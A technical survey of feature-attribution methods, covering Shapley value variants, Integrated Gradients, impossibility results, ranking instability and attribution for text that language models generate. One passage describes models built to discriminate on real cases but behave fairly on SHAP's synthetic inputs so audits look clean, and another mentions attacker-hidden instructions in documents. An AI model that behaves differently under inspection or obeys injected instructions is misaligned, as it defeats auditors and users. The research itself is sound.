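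The prompt's wording also affects the win rate. Rewording the prompt for short film reviews changed the win rate of GPT-2's attention maps from 43% to 73%. With the prompt that gave 73%, the model classified only 52% of the reviews correctly, so the map was fairly accurate even though the model was close to guessing. A network that has learned nothing can also have a map with a high win rate, because some words affect a random network's output more than others, and a good map would find them. Showing that a map reflects learning therefore requires comparisons with both random networks and random words.

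## Shapley values and Integrated Gradients as guides to what would change the output

In general, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients don't establish how changing an input would change the output, even when they are calculated exactly. A loan applicant who sees a large negative score for income can't conclude that a higher income would help, and an auditor who sees a zero for gender can't conclude that changing the gender would make no difference. One reason is that the scores depend on what replaces a missing input, which a heatmap usually doesn't show.

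### What replaces a missing input

For Shapley values, the rule for filling the gap left by a missing input matters when inputs are correlated. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a small example. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the second always copies the first. The model uses only the first:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

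The output for the input (1, 1) is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the Shapley values sum to the difference, 0.5.

Conditional Shapley values replace a missing input with values that occur alongside the inputs still present. If only x₂ = 1 is present, x₁ must also be 1, because the two always match, so the expected output is 1. Interventional Shapley values replace a missing input with values from the data, regardless of the other inputs. In the same case, x₁ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the expected output is 0.5.

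| Inputs present | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of x₁** | **0.25** | **0.5** |
| **Shapley value of x₂** | **0.25** | **0** |

Under the conditional rule, whichever input is added first raises the output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25 when averaged over the two orders. Under the interventional rule, x₁ adds 0.5 and x₂ adds nothing in either order. The conditional rule therefore gives half the credit to x₂, which does not affect the model's output.

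Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake. Lundberg and Lee's definition is the conditional one, but the independence assumption in their software, SHAP, turns it into the interventional one. Janzing and colleagues argue that this shortcut gives the right definition. They distinguish the features of a real person or object from the numbers entered into a program. A person's income may affect their savings, but typing a different income into the program does not change the savings entry. We therefore don't need a theory of how income and savings are related to find out what the program does with its entries.

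They also ran experiments on linear models, in which the interventional values came closer to the correct attributions. But they defined the correct attribution as a feature's coefficient times its distance from the average, which for a linear model is the interventional Shapley value. The experiments therefore show that the calculation works, but not which definition to choose.

Other researchers have defended the conditional rule. Sarpong and Commey cite Aas, Jullum and Løland, who work on risk management and object that interventional values rely on inputs that never occur. In the example, the interventional rule runs the model on (0, 1), which does not appear in the data.

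Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that both rules have serious problems and call the choice a "catch-22". Conditional values depend on which inputs someone lists. In the toy model, x₁ gets the full 0.5 if the explanation leaves out x₂, while each input gets about 0.17 if it includes a third copy, even though the model's behavior is identical. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore disagree just because one listed a perfect stand-in for a protected attribute as a separate input.

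Interventional Shapley values depend on how the model handles impossible combinations of features, which its training never covered. A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones that SHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right rule depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know about the bank's model, so the interventional rule is appropriate. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares much more about the disease than about any one model, so the conditional rule may be better.

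They tested both cases. For loans, they trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in such a model a feature's interventional value equals the change in the log odds from moving that feature to its average.

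The gene experiment is more informative. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a model that tends to use only one gene from each correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they also credited genes that the model did not use. Switching to a model that spreads its weight over correlated genes also helped interventional values recover more of the 40. Fitting that second model took seconds, whereas the preparatory calculation for the conditional values took six hours on a laptop.

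The conditional rule might also help an auditor who suspects that a model uses a stand-in for a protected attribute. If a lending model uses postcode but not ethnicity, ethnicity has an interventional value of zero, but its conditional value may be well above zero because ethnicity carries information about postcode. Chen and colleagues note that ordinary correlation analysis can also reveal such stand-ins.

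Another proposal, from *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020), is to account for what causes what in the world. The paper's example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. The season affects the temperature, so the method is meant to give the season some credit, which interventional values never do. In the toy model, the method gives x₁ 0.5 and x₂ 0 if x₁ causes x₂, because changing x₂ would then leave x₁ unchanged. If x₂ causes x₁, it gives each input 0.25. The model and the data are the same in both cases, so testing the model cannot settle which answer is right.

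For an audit of what a model does with its inputs, Janzing and colleagues have the better argument, provided someone also checks how much the result depends on unrealistic inputs. A published Shapley value is hard to interpret without the rule used to fill in removed inputs.

### What a missing word means

Suppose a classifier for texts about Asian cities reacts only to the word "Hong". Computing the Shapley values for "She moved to Hong Kong" requires running the classifier with "Hong" missing and "Kong" present. A conditional rule would fill the gap with a word likely to come before "Kong" in that sentence, which would nearly always be "Hong". The two words would then share the credit, like x₁ and x₂. An interventional rule might produce "She moved to table Kong", which is probably unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

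Many papers on language models use neither rule and simply delete the word. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) does this with prompts that list a patient's symptoms and ask for the likely disease. Deleting one symptom from a list leaves a natural prompt, but deleting "Hong" from "She moved to Hong Kong" leaves an unnatural sentence, and deleting "not" from "not good" leaves a natural phrase with the opposite meaning. Deletion also shortens the text and shifts the position of every later word, and these changes can themselves affect the output.

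Naudot and colleagues use the empty string left after deleting every part as the baseline. They point out that this is still a valid input for a language model. The baseline value is therefore the model's response to that input rather than a neutral zero.

### The same score for opposite behaviour

Correlation is no problem when there is only one input, but the score can still mislead. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a person whose result depends on a single number x:

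f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

In the population, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the average result is 0. A person with x = 1 gets a result of 2, so the Shapley value of x is +2. Since 2 is the maximum, any change to x would lower the result, but the person may conclude from the positive Shapley value that raising x further would raise it.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this failure is general. Someone who sees only the attribution scores often cannot work out how the output responds to changes near the actual input. Two functions illustrate why, with the baseline at 0 and the input at 1. One is a straight line, f(x) = x. The other rises with slope 3 to a peak of 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls with slope −1.

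Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for each. Integrated Gradients computes this by averaging slopes. For the peaked function, the slope is 3 on half of the path and −1 on the other half, which averages to 1. If the input rises from 1 to 1.1, the straight line rises to 1.1 and the peaked function falls to 0.9.

The reverse can also happen. A function that matches the straight line near x = 1 but equals 3 at the baseline has an attribution of 1 − 3 = −2, even though it responds to changes near the input exactly as the line does.

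To turn this into a theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as running a statistical test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises as a feature increases near the input, and the alternative that it falls. The test can be any rule that maps the attribution scores to a probability of rejecting the null. Its specificity is the probability that it keeps the null when the null is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null when the alternative is true. Both are worst cases over all the models under consideration.

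A user who ignores the scores and rejects the null hypothesis 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Random guessing always gives a sum of 1. The theorem states that no test based on the scores can guarantee more:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The result applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score equals the score it would get from its own function alone. Interventional Shapley values have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, except on some architectures where it is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional Shapley values but have not proved one.

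The theorem also requires the class of models to include ones that behave in either of the two ways near the input and continue as piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition, but linear models do not, and for them the scores do reveal how the output responds. The baseline must also include some values outside the neighbourhood of the input, as a blank image or an average over the training data normally does.

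The proof generalises the pair of functions. With a single feature, completeness fixes the score as the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. One can choose any behaviour near the input, such as a rise, and then adjust the function elsewhere until the baseline average gives a chosen score, say zero. Doing the same for a fall produces a second function with the same score. Any test based on the score must therefore reject the null hypothesis with the same probability p for both functions, so its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p. For many features, one builds the model as a sum of single-feature functions, and linearity reduces each score to the one-feature case.

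A score is only a summary, so some different models will share the same score. The proof also shows that there are always two such models that differ in exactly the respect the user wants to test.

### From the worst case to trained networks

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the scores are misleading in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this with a family of functions too simple for the main theorem to cover, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. With a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time.

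They also tested trained networks, ten on each of five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three standard image datasets. For 20 examples per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and recorded the output. The tasks included predicting from the scores whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

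SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing, but these results are harder to interpret because each feature was a single pixel, which may have had very little effect on the output.

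The tasks also favoured local methods because they concerned small changes to the input, whereas SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare the input with a baseline that may be far from it. The poor results are therefore partly due to a mismatch between method and question. But few users are likely to notice the mismatch, because gradients produce similar-looking heatmaps.

Bilodeau and colleagues give an example from medicine. In a 2021 *Nature* study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, Liu and colleagues computed a Shapley value for each criterion. They concluded that criteria with values near zero had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, which compares patients' survival under different treatments. The theorem concerns continuous inputs, so it does not strictly apply if each criterion is either in force or not. But the inference is still unsafe, because a criterion could have a value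 near zero if its effects in different contexts cancel out, as they do for "good" in the toy scorer.

They propose defining the question precisely and then testing it on the model. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, one can run the model with many different values of that feature and check whether the output changes. If the output never depends on the feature, this test never gives a false positive. If it does, the chance of missing the effect shrinks quickly as the number of runs grows, as long as there is a limit on how steeply the output can change. In one of their examples, the question is whether a 5% change to ten pixels of an X-ray, where a watermark appears, changes the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, without false positives.

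That is a lot of computation for one question, and the amount grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. Many questions about text need much less. For example, testing a name swap in a single application takes two runs.

### How far the theorem reaches words

In text, "near the input" has no obvious meaning. The theorem applies directly to the embeddings, which are continuous, but actual edits replace whole words.

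Bilodeau and colleagues write that the same proof would work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. A position in a text meets this condition because it can hold any of tens of thousands of tokens. The neighbourhood then becomes a set of substitutions of interest, such as replacing "good" with "fine" or "bad". If the baseline is a mask token, completeness constrains only the outputs on the original and masked texts. A sufficiently flexible model could therefore give any output for "fine" or "bad" while the map stayed the same.

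Deletion is different because each word has only two states, present and absent. In a one-word text, completeness makes the word's score equal to the effect of deleting it. The same is true in a longer text if the words do not interact. The scores therefore correctly give the effect of deletion for the additive models in the proof, and they can be wrong only when words interact.

Such failures are easy to construct. Scorer A below is the toy scorer for "not good", and Scorer B is a variant with different scores for the single words.

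| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Empty text | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | −1 | −5 |
| "good" | +2 | −2 |
| "not good" | −3 | −3 |
| Shapley value of "not" | −3 | −3 |
| Shapley value of "good" | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of deleting "good" from "not good" | +2 | −2 |

The two maps are identical, but deleting "good" raises the output by 2 in Scorer A and lowers it by 2 in Scorer B. Integrated Gradients also gives −3 and 0 for both scorers if half-present words follow the same simple rule as before. So even for deletion, the most favourable case, the map alone does not establish which way the output would move. Whether trained language models often behave like this pair is an empirical question.

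### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Correlation also causes problems for a user who only wants to know which inputs matter most, not to predict changes. In the example with two matching inputs, a model that uses only x₂ fits the data as well as the model that uses only x₁. The interventional values for x₁ and x₂ are 0.5 and 0 in the model that uses x₁, and 0 and 0.5 in the model that uses x₂. The model a developer gets may depend on the random numbers used in training.

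In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it more importance. A stable ranking stays the same when the model is retrained. A complete ranking orders every pair of features without ties. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness of scores that add up.

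The proof takes four lines, and they checked it in the proof assistant Lean. In the example, a complete ranking must put one input first, say x₁. If the ranking is stable, x₁ must also come first for the model that uses only x₂. But a faithful ranking of that model puts x₂ first, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful. The general theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, the first ranks higher for some model and the second ranks higher for another.

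Two features can be highly correlated and still keep the same order of importance when a model is retrained. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs in a set of real loan data, even though applicants' age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, because age was clearly the more important of the two. But in 52 of 77 public datasets, retraining reversed the order of at least one correlated pair more than 10% of the time. In a simulation with 6,602 refused loan applicants and 25 retrained models, the main reason given for refusal would have depended on the model for 43% of the applicants.

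As a remedy, they propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains many models, averages the importance scores and reports a tie when two features are interchangeable. In the two-input example, averaging the two models gives each input 0.25, as the conditional rule does for either model alone. On simulated data with highly correlated features, a single model's ranking of two such features flipped in 48% of comparisons, and averaging over 25 models reduced this to less than 1%.

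Real data can require more models. In a breast cancer dataset, the perimeter and the area of the largest cells have a correlation of 0.98. The order of these two features flipped about 45% of the time with single models and 30% of the time with averages over 25 models. The paper reports no flips with averages over 50, but this is probably an artefact, because there were only 50 models in total and every average would have contained the same ones. Reducing the rate to 5% would take about 120 models according to the paper's formula.

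Averaging across models also changes what the explanation describes. A refused applicant may want to know why the bank's model refused the loan, and the 24 other models played no part in that decision. A single fixed model has a reproducible ranking, so the instability matters mainly when a developer retrains the model or someone treats the ranking as a fact about the world.

The evidence for language models is more limited. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, five times on film reviews and ranked the words by attention. The order was unstable for 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs, including "not" and "bad". They call this result preliminary because the theorem does not formally cover attention weights. Few developers could afford to train a large language model 25 times to explain it.

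### Scores for randomly sampled answers

Shapley's theorem assumes a fixed output for each set of inputs, but when a model samples its answers randomly, the output can vary for the same inputs. Naudot and colleagues examine which of the Shapley value's guarantees still hold in that case.

Shapley values are no longer guaranteed to add up to the output if the scorer can return different scores for the same text. Suppose we compute them for "not good" and rerun the scorer each time the formula uses an output. The score for "not" alone is used twice, once when "not" is added first and once when "good" is added to it. If the scorer returns −1 the first time and −0.6 the second, the value of "good" is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−3 + 0.6) = −0.2. The value of "not" is still −3, so the total is −3.2, but the output for "not good" is −3. If the scorer had returned the same score for "not" both times, the two uses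 would have cancelled in the total.

Two other guarantees hold in a weaker form. Symmetry requires equal scores for parts with equal effects, and the null-player rule requires a score of zero for a part with no effect. Naudot and colleagues prove that both still hold if the measured outputs match exactly, but randomly sampled answers seldom do. A word that makes no difference to the model will usually get a nonzero score because the answers with and without it came from different draws.

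One solution is to store the first answer for each combination of parts and reuse it. This restores all three guarantees and requires far fewer runs. Two other methods need even less computation but give up some of the guarantees. One computes Shapley values within a small window that slides along the text, leaving the rest of the text in place. The other deletes one part at a time.

| Method | Scores add up | Equal effects, equal scores | No effect, zero score | Runs for ten parts |
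|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, fresh answers | No | If measured outputs match | If measured outputs match | 10,240 |
| Shapley, stored answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of three parts | No | No | Yes | At most 64 |
| Deleting one part at a time | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

The "yes" for stored answers means only that the scores add up exactly for one random set of answers. A second set would give different scores. A word with no real influence can still receive credit, because the stored answers with and without it may differ by chance. Naudot and colleagues warn that storing answers can make a system look less random than it is. Averaging many answers for each combination reduces the noise but takes more computation, and the scores still do not add up exactly if new answers are drawn each time.

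They tried the methods on the symptom prompts with GPT-4.1 mini, measuring how similar each answer was in meaning to the answer to the full prompt. The version with stored answers agreed most consistently with the version that used fresh ones, and deleting one part at a time agreed less consistently. This test compares approximations with a noisy Shapley calculation and does not check whether any of the scores predict the effect of changing the prompt. A high score for a symptom means only that the answer tended to resemble the original more when the symptom was present. Without the symptom, the model may have changed the diagnosis or phrased the same diagnosis differently.

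## Maps of text that the model generated itself

A classifier reads a text and returns one output, so it is clear what counts as input. When a language model writes an answer, each token it writes becomes an input to all later predictions. An attribution map for a word late in the answer could treat the generated prefix (the part of the answer already written) as input that helps explain the word, as output that itself needs explaining, or as fixed context. Each choice produces a different map, even with the same model, text and attribution method.

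### Three maps for one French word

Suppose a prompt asks for a French translation of "The dog is black", and the model writes "Le chien est noir". *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) uses this example to separate three questions.

| Question | Output to explain | Tokens that can receive credit |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the tokens so far made "noir" likely? | "noir" | The prompt and "Le chien est" |
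| Given "Le chien est", which prompt tokens made "noir" likely? | "noir" | The prompt only |
| Which prompt tokens made this translation likely? | "Le chien est noir" | The prompt only |

For the first question, Integrated Gradients puts most of the credit on "Le chien est", which sets up a French adjective. For the second, it puts most of the credit on "black". The third question concerns the probability of the whole translation, which is a product over its tokens, so the log-probabilities add up:

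log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the answer. In this sum, "dog" can be credited for making "chien" likely, even if it adds little to the probability of "noir" once the model has written "chien".

All three maps can be correct. Someone who wants to know whether the model took the colour from the English sentence needs the second map, and the first would mislead them.

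### Five choices behind a map

Nguyen proposes that every map of generated text should come with an Attribution Contract, which states five choices. The output is the token or passage to explain. The score is the number that the method divides among the features, such as a token's probability. The eligible features are those that can receive credit. The conditioning is the part of the input that keeps its actual value but cannot receive credit. The process is the way the model generates text. Most models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model fills in a masked text over several passes, so one can also ask which pass settled the answer. The contract does not include the attribution method or its baseline, so a report should also state those.

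To find out how much these choices matter, Nguyen had OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, answer 120 questions from a public dataset in at most 16 tokens each. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zeros, to explain each generated token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

When all tokens could receive attribution, the generated prefix received 29% of it on average, ignoring signs, and the question received 25%. The system prompt, which holds standing instructions, received 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the start-of-text token, which has no content. A reader who treated this as a map of the question would therefore misread about three quarters of the attribution.

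Holding the prefix fixed also changed the order of the prompt tokens. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.63, and on average the two top-five lists shared 56% of their tokens. A toy formula shows how this can happen. Let a and b be two prompt tokens and c a generated one, each 0 when absent and 1 when present, and let the output be

F = 3a + 4bc

If all three rise together from 0 to 1, Integrated Gradients gives 3 points to a and splits the other 4 equally between b and c, so a ranks above b. If c stays at 1 instead, b gets all 4 and ranks above a.

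Nguyen then changed only the score. For the same generated tokens, the correlation between prompt rankings was 0.57 for the logit and the log-probability, 0.62 for the logit and the probability, and 0.47 for the log-probability and the probability. The rankings can differ even though all three scores put the candidates for the next word in the same order. A prompt token that raises the logits of "noir" and "blanc" equally does not make "noir" more probable relative to "blanc". And a word's probability can be close to zero over much of the path from the baseline, so explaining the probability gives those stretches very little weight.

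### Methods that explain different numbers

Several recent methods explain different numbers, although they look like competitors. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) presents three gradient maps for a single prediction. One explains the logit of a chosen word, another the whole distribution over possible next words, and the third the model's confidence, or how sharply that distribution peaks. The choice of map matters when there is no single right word. When a Llama model translated a line of Dante that allowed several English phrasings, the map for the whole distribution assigned influence to several words of the Italian phrase. A map for one English word would have explained an arbitrary option. In deletion tests with six models and two datasets, the maps for the distribution and for confidence significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations.

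Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare the probability of the response given the full prompt with its probability when one prompt token is unknown:

Aᵢ = log [ p(response | prompt) / p(response | prompt with token i unknown) ]

Shilpika and colleagues calculate the lower probability by averaging over every token that could stand in that position, weighted by how likely the model finds each one given the rest of the prompt. Because this rule is conditional, like the one for Shapley values, both halves of "Hong Kong" would score about zero even if the answer depended on them. The researchers state that their score concerns the probabilities of texts and not the model's decision process.

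*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the response fixed. It replaces all the prompt tokens under study with an end-of-text token, measures the change in the response's log-probability, and divides that change among the tokens. Positive scores mark tokens that support the response, and negative scores mark those that oppose it. The total change is measured, but the individual shares depend on a convention. For example, when two quantities inside the network change together, the method splits their joint effect equally.

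*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) explains one target token at a time. It combines a measure of curvature, which can detect influence that a near-zero gradient misses, with the change in the model's prediction when a token is masked. It then multiplies the result by a weight based on attention. The final score can rank tokens, but its size does not correspond to any particular change in the output.

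HETA outscored nine other methods on a dataset that its developers built, in which an irrelevant story precedes the passage that answers a question. The paper defines the score as the share of credit on that passage minus the share on the story. HETA never assigns negative credit, so this difference cannot exceed 1, yet the paper reports values from 4.25 to 5.10. This makes the size of HETA's advantage hard to interpret.

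### Scores that no longer add up

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. This design undermines the completeness of Integrated Gradients. As the method moves from the baseline to the actual text, the router may switch experts and the output may jump. Gradients do not capture jumps. For example, if an output rises steadily by 1 along the path and also jumps up by 1 halfway, Integrated Gradients gives a total contribution of 1, although the output changed by 2.

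Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in the output for 60 of the questions. When the router chose experts afresh at each point on the path, using more points did not reliably reduce the gap. The median gap was 56% of the change with 20 points, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When the router kept the experts it had chosen for the actual text, the gap fell from 37% with 50 points to 17% with 200. But the scores then describe a different network, one whose experts are already chosen.

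These maps lack completeness, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues about what can be inferred from such scores does not apply to them. That does not make the maps more informative about the effects of changing the input.

The rankings were still of some use. When Nguyen removed tokens one at a time, starting with the top-ranked, the score fell faster than with random orders for 91% of the generated tokens. In the reverse test, which restores tokens in order of rank, the ranking beat random orders for 78%. The size of the completeness gap correlated only weakly with success on either test (−0.26 and −0.22). Nguyen's conclusion that the rankings are correct is too generous, because a ranking passes by beating the average of five random ones. Some of the advantage may also come from formatting tokens, whose removal can disrupt a model regardless of the question.

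All these results come from applying Integrated Gradients to very short answers, mostly on one small model. In an answer with a thousand tokens of reasoning, the prefix would be much longer than the question and would probably receive a share larger than 29%, but the experiment does not test this.

### An invented fact in a summary

Nguyen describes a developer whose model invented a fact while summarizing a document. The developer computes an attribution map for the invented word, dividing credit between the document and the summary so far. Most of the credit goes to the words just before the invented one, and little goes to the document. The developer concludes that the document had no influence and that the model made up the fact from its own earlier words.

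Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. The map correctly identifies which tokens helped predict the next one, but a large share for the summary so far does not show that the document was irrelevant. To find out which parts of the document contributed, the developer should hold the summary so far fixed and divide the credit among the document's tokens only. The developer can use the first map to look for problems in how the model continues its own text, and the second to find a passage that the model may have misread.

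The recommended map can also mislead. Suppose the model misreads a passage and writes in the first sentence of its summary that a company went bankrupt, then invents a date for the bankruptcy in the third. When the first two sentences are held fixed, the misread passage may get almost no credit for the date, although the error started there. Nguyen acknowledges in a footnote that the scores add up to the prompt's contribution given the prefix, not to the model's total behaviour. A score for the whole summary would include the passage's effect on the first sentence, but also its effects on everything else.

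*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), a widely used method, has the same limitation when it explains a single statement. It removes random sets of sentences from the documents in a prompt and records how probable the original response remains each time. It then fits a linear formula in which most sentences have a weight of zero and the other weights predict the effect of removing a sentence. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

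Contributive attribution looks for whatever led the model to make a statement, while corroborative attribution looks for whatever supports the statement. If a model misreads a sentence, nothing in the document may support its claim, but a contributive method can still find the sentence it misread. When instructions that attackers had hidden in a document changed the model's response, ContextCite, a contributive method, ranked those instructions first more than 95% of the time. But to explain one statement, ContextCite holds the earlier part of the response fixed, so it misses any influence that passed through an earlier statement.

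### Tracing credit back through earlier sentences

In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) try to recover this indirect influence with a method called CAGE. Unlike graphs that link features inside the model, CAGE's graph links tokens or sentences from the prompt and the answer.

CAGE applies an ordinary attribution method to each generated sentence, and any earlier text can receive credit. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the others so that each generated sentence's scores sum to 1. It then passes any credit given to a generated sentence back to that sentence's own sources, repeating this until all the credit is on the prompt.

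Suppose a prompt contains the sentences "Ann has 3 boxes of 4 pens" and "She gives away 2 pens". The model writes "Ann starts with 12 pens" and then "That leaves 10". The shares below are invented for illustration.

| Source | Share for "Ann starts with 12 pens" | Direct share for "That leaves 10" | Share for "That leaves 10" after tracing back |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 boxes of 4 pens" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 |
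| "gives away 2 pens" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36 |
| "Ann starts with 12 pens" | – | 0.6 | – |

A map that simply drops the generated sentence makes the gift look three times as important as the boxes. After tracing back, the boxes matter more. For longer answers, one can put the direct shares into a matrix A and add up the paths of every length:

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, A² covers paths through one intermediate sentence, A³ covers paths through two, and so on.

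Walker and Ewetz added CAGE to five attribution methods and tested it on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test inserted irrelevant sentences into maths problems and measured how well the maps covered the relevant sentences. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. The gains varied widely. On the larger Llama model, coverage rose from 0.26 to 0.44 for a deletion method but fell from 0.16 to 0.15 for Integrated Gradients.

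The coverage measure used to evaluate CAGE counts a relevant sentence only if its share of the credit is between half and one and a half times an equal share. Passing credit back through a graph tends to spread it out, so some of CAGE's gain may arise because the measure gives higher scores to even maps. Better evidence comes from tests in which the researchers deleted prompt sentences in order of credit and recorded how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE outperformed the same method without the graph in all 120 comparisons, with average gains of 11% to 16% across three sets of tests.

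Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction, not as an account of the model's internal computation. The graph assumes that influence passes along in proportion, which can be wrong. "That leaves 10" might depend on "Ann starts with 12 pens" only for its phrasing, while the earlier sentence depends on the boxes for its number. CAGE would still multiply the two shares and credit the boxes with an influence on "That leaves 10" that they did not have. Setting negative scores to zero also hides anything in the prompt that made the output less likely. When Walker and Ewetz removed this restriction and the rescaling, the scores could grow out of control and flip signs.

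In another of Walker and Ewetz's examples, a model had to list three of five facts and chose facts 2, 3 and 5. CAGE gave fact 2 some credit for the later choices of facts 3 and 5, which they interpret as the model keeping track of what it has already used. The graph does not establish this, because fact 2 would receive credit whenever the first item on the list influenced the later ones, for example by setting their format.

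The same problem arises in conversations where a model uses tools such as a booking system. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. Ordinary attribution gives the highest score to a message confirming the cancellation, which contains nothing about insurance. The paper's method also traces the earlier messages to their own sources, and reaches the customer's health reason for cancelling and a database record of the insurance. Across four open models, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%. Language models produced the reference answers, and people checked samples of them.

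Many of these conversations came from GPT-4.1, whose internals are not public, so Tang and colleagues used other models to compute the scores. The results therefore show where the information in a transcript probably came from, but not what GPT-4.1 relied on. This may be enough for an auditor who only wants to check the refund promise against the customer's record.

### Removing steps from a chain of thought

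Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often more than a hundred sentences long, before they answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) shows that different tests pick out different sentences in a chain as the most important. The paper studies 20 chains that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote for ten hard maths problems.

One test interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once. In this test, calculations changed the answer most. A second test had the model rewrite the rest of its reasoning 100 times from each point, and compared the answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a different one. By this measure, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt mattered more than calculations, probably because a model with a plan will usually carry out a calculation even if the original calculation sentence is replaced.

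Another test blocked the model's attention to one sentence, left the rest of the text unchanged, and measured the effect on each later sentence. The results correlated only weakly with those from rewriting, at about 0.20 on average. Some of the disagreement is noise, but the tests also measure different things: rewriting measures a sentence's total effect, including its influence through the text that follows, while blocking attention is meant to isolate the direct effect.

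*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, June 2026) presents a method called AttriCoT that needs less computation. It divides the question, the reasoning and the answer into units, such as sentences. It then removes one unit, leaves the others unchanged, and runs the model over the remaining text to find the average log-probability per token of each later unit. Each run measures the effect of one unit on everything after it, so a text of 150 units needs about 150 runs, and the model generates no new text.

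For each generated unit t, AttriCoT then fits a linear formula:

average log-probability of unit t = γₜ + Σⱼ wⱼₜ × (1 if unit j is present, 0 if not)

The sum runs over the units before t, and γₜ is a constant. The weight wⱼₜ is the importance of unit j for unit t. Unless the user turns on an optional penalty for large weights, the fitted weight is just the fall in log-probability when unit j alone is missing. A variant that also removes random pairs of units takes twice as many runs and usually gives slightly better results.

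Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five datasets of maths, science, general knowledge and logic problems. For each target, they removed the units that a method ranked highest, up to 20% of those preceding the target, and measured how far the target's log-probability fell. AttriCoT beat the better version of Bogdan and colleagues' sentence-masking method in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Its lead was between 3% and 19% on school maths problems and close to zero on logic puzzles. The evaluation favours AttriCoT because AttriCoT ranks units by how deleting them affects the same log-probability that the evaluation measures, whereas the masking method measures changes in the whole distribution over next words.

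Language models that ranked the units themselves did much worse than AttriCoT, so asking a model which steps mattered is a poor substitute for removing them. For one model's reasoning on the school maths problems, AttriCoT scored 231, the model's own rankings at most 107, and those of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, at most 136.

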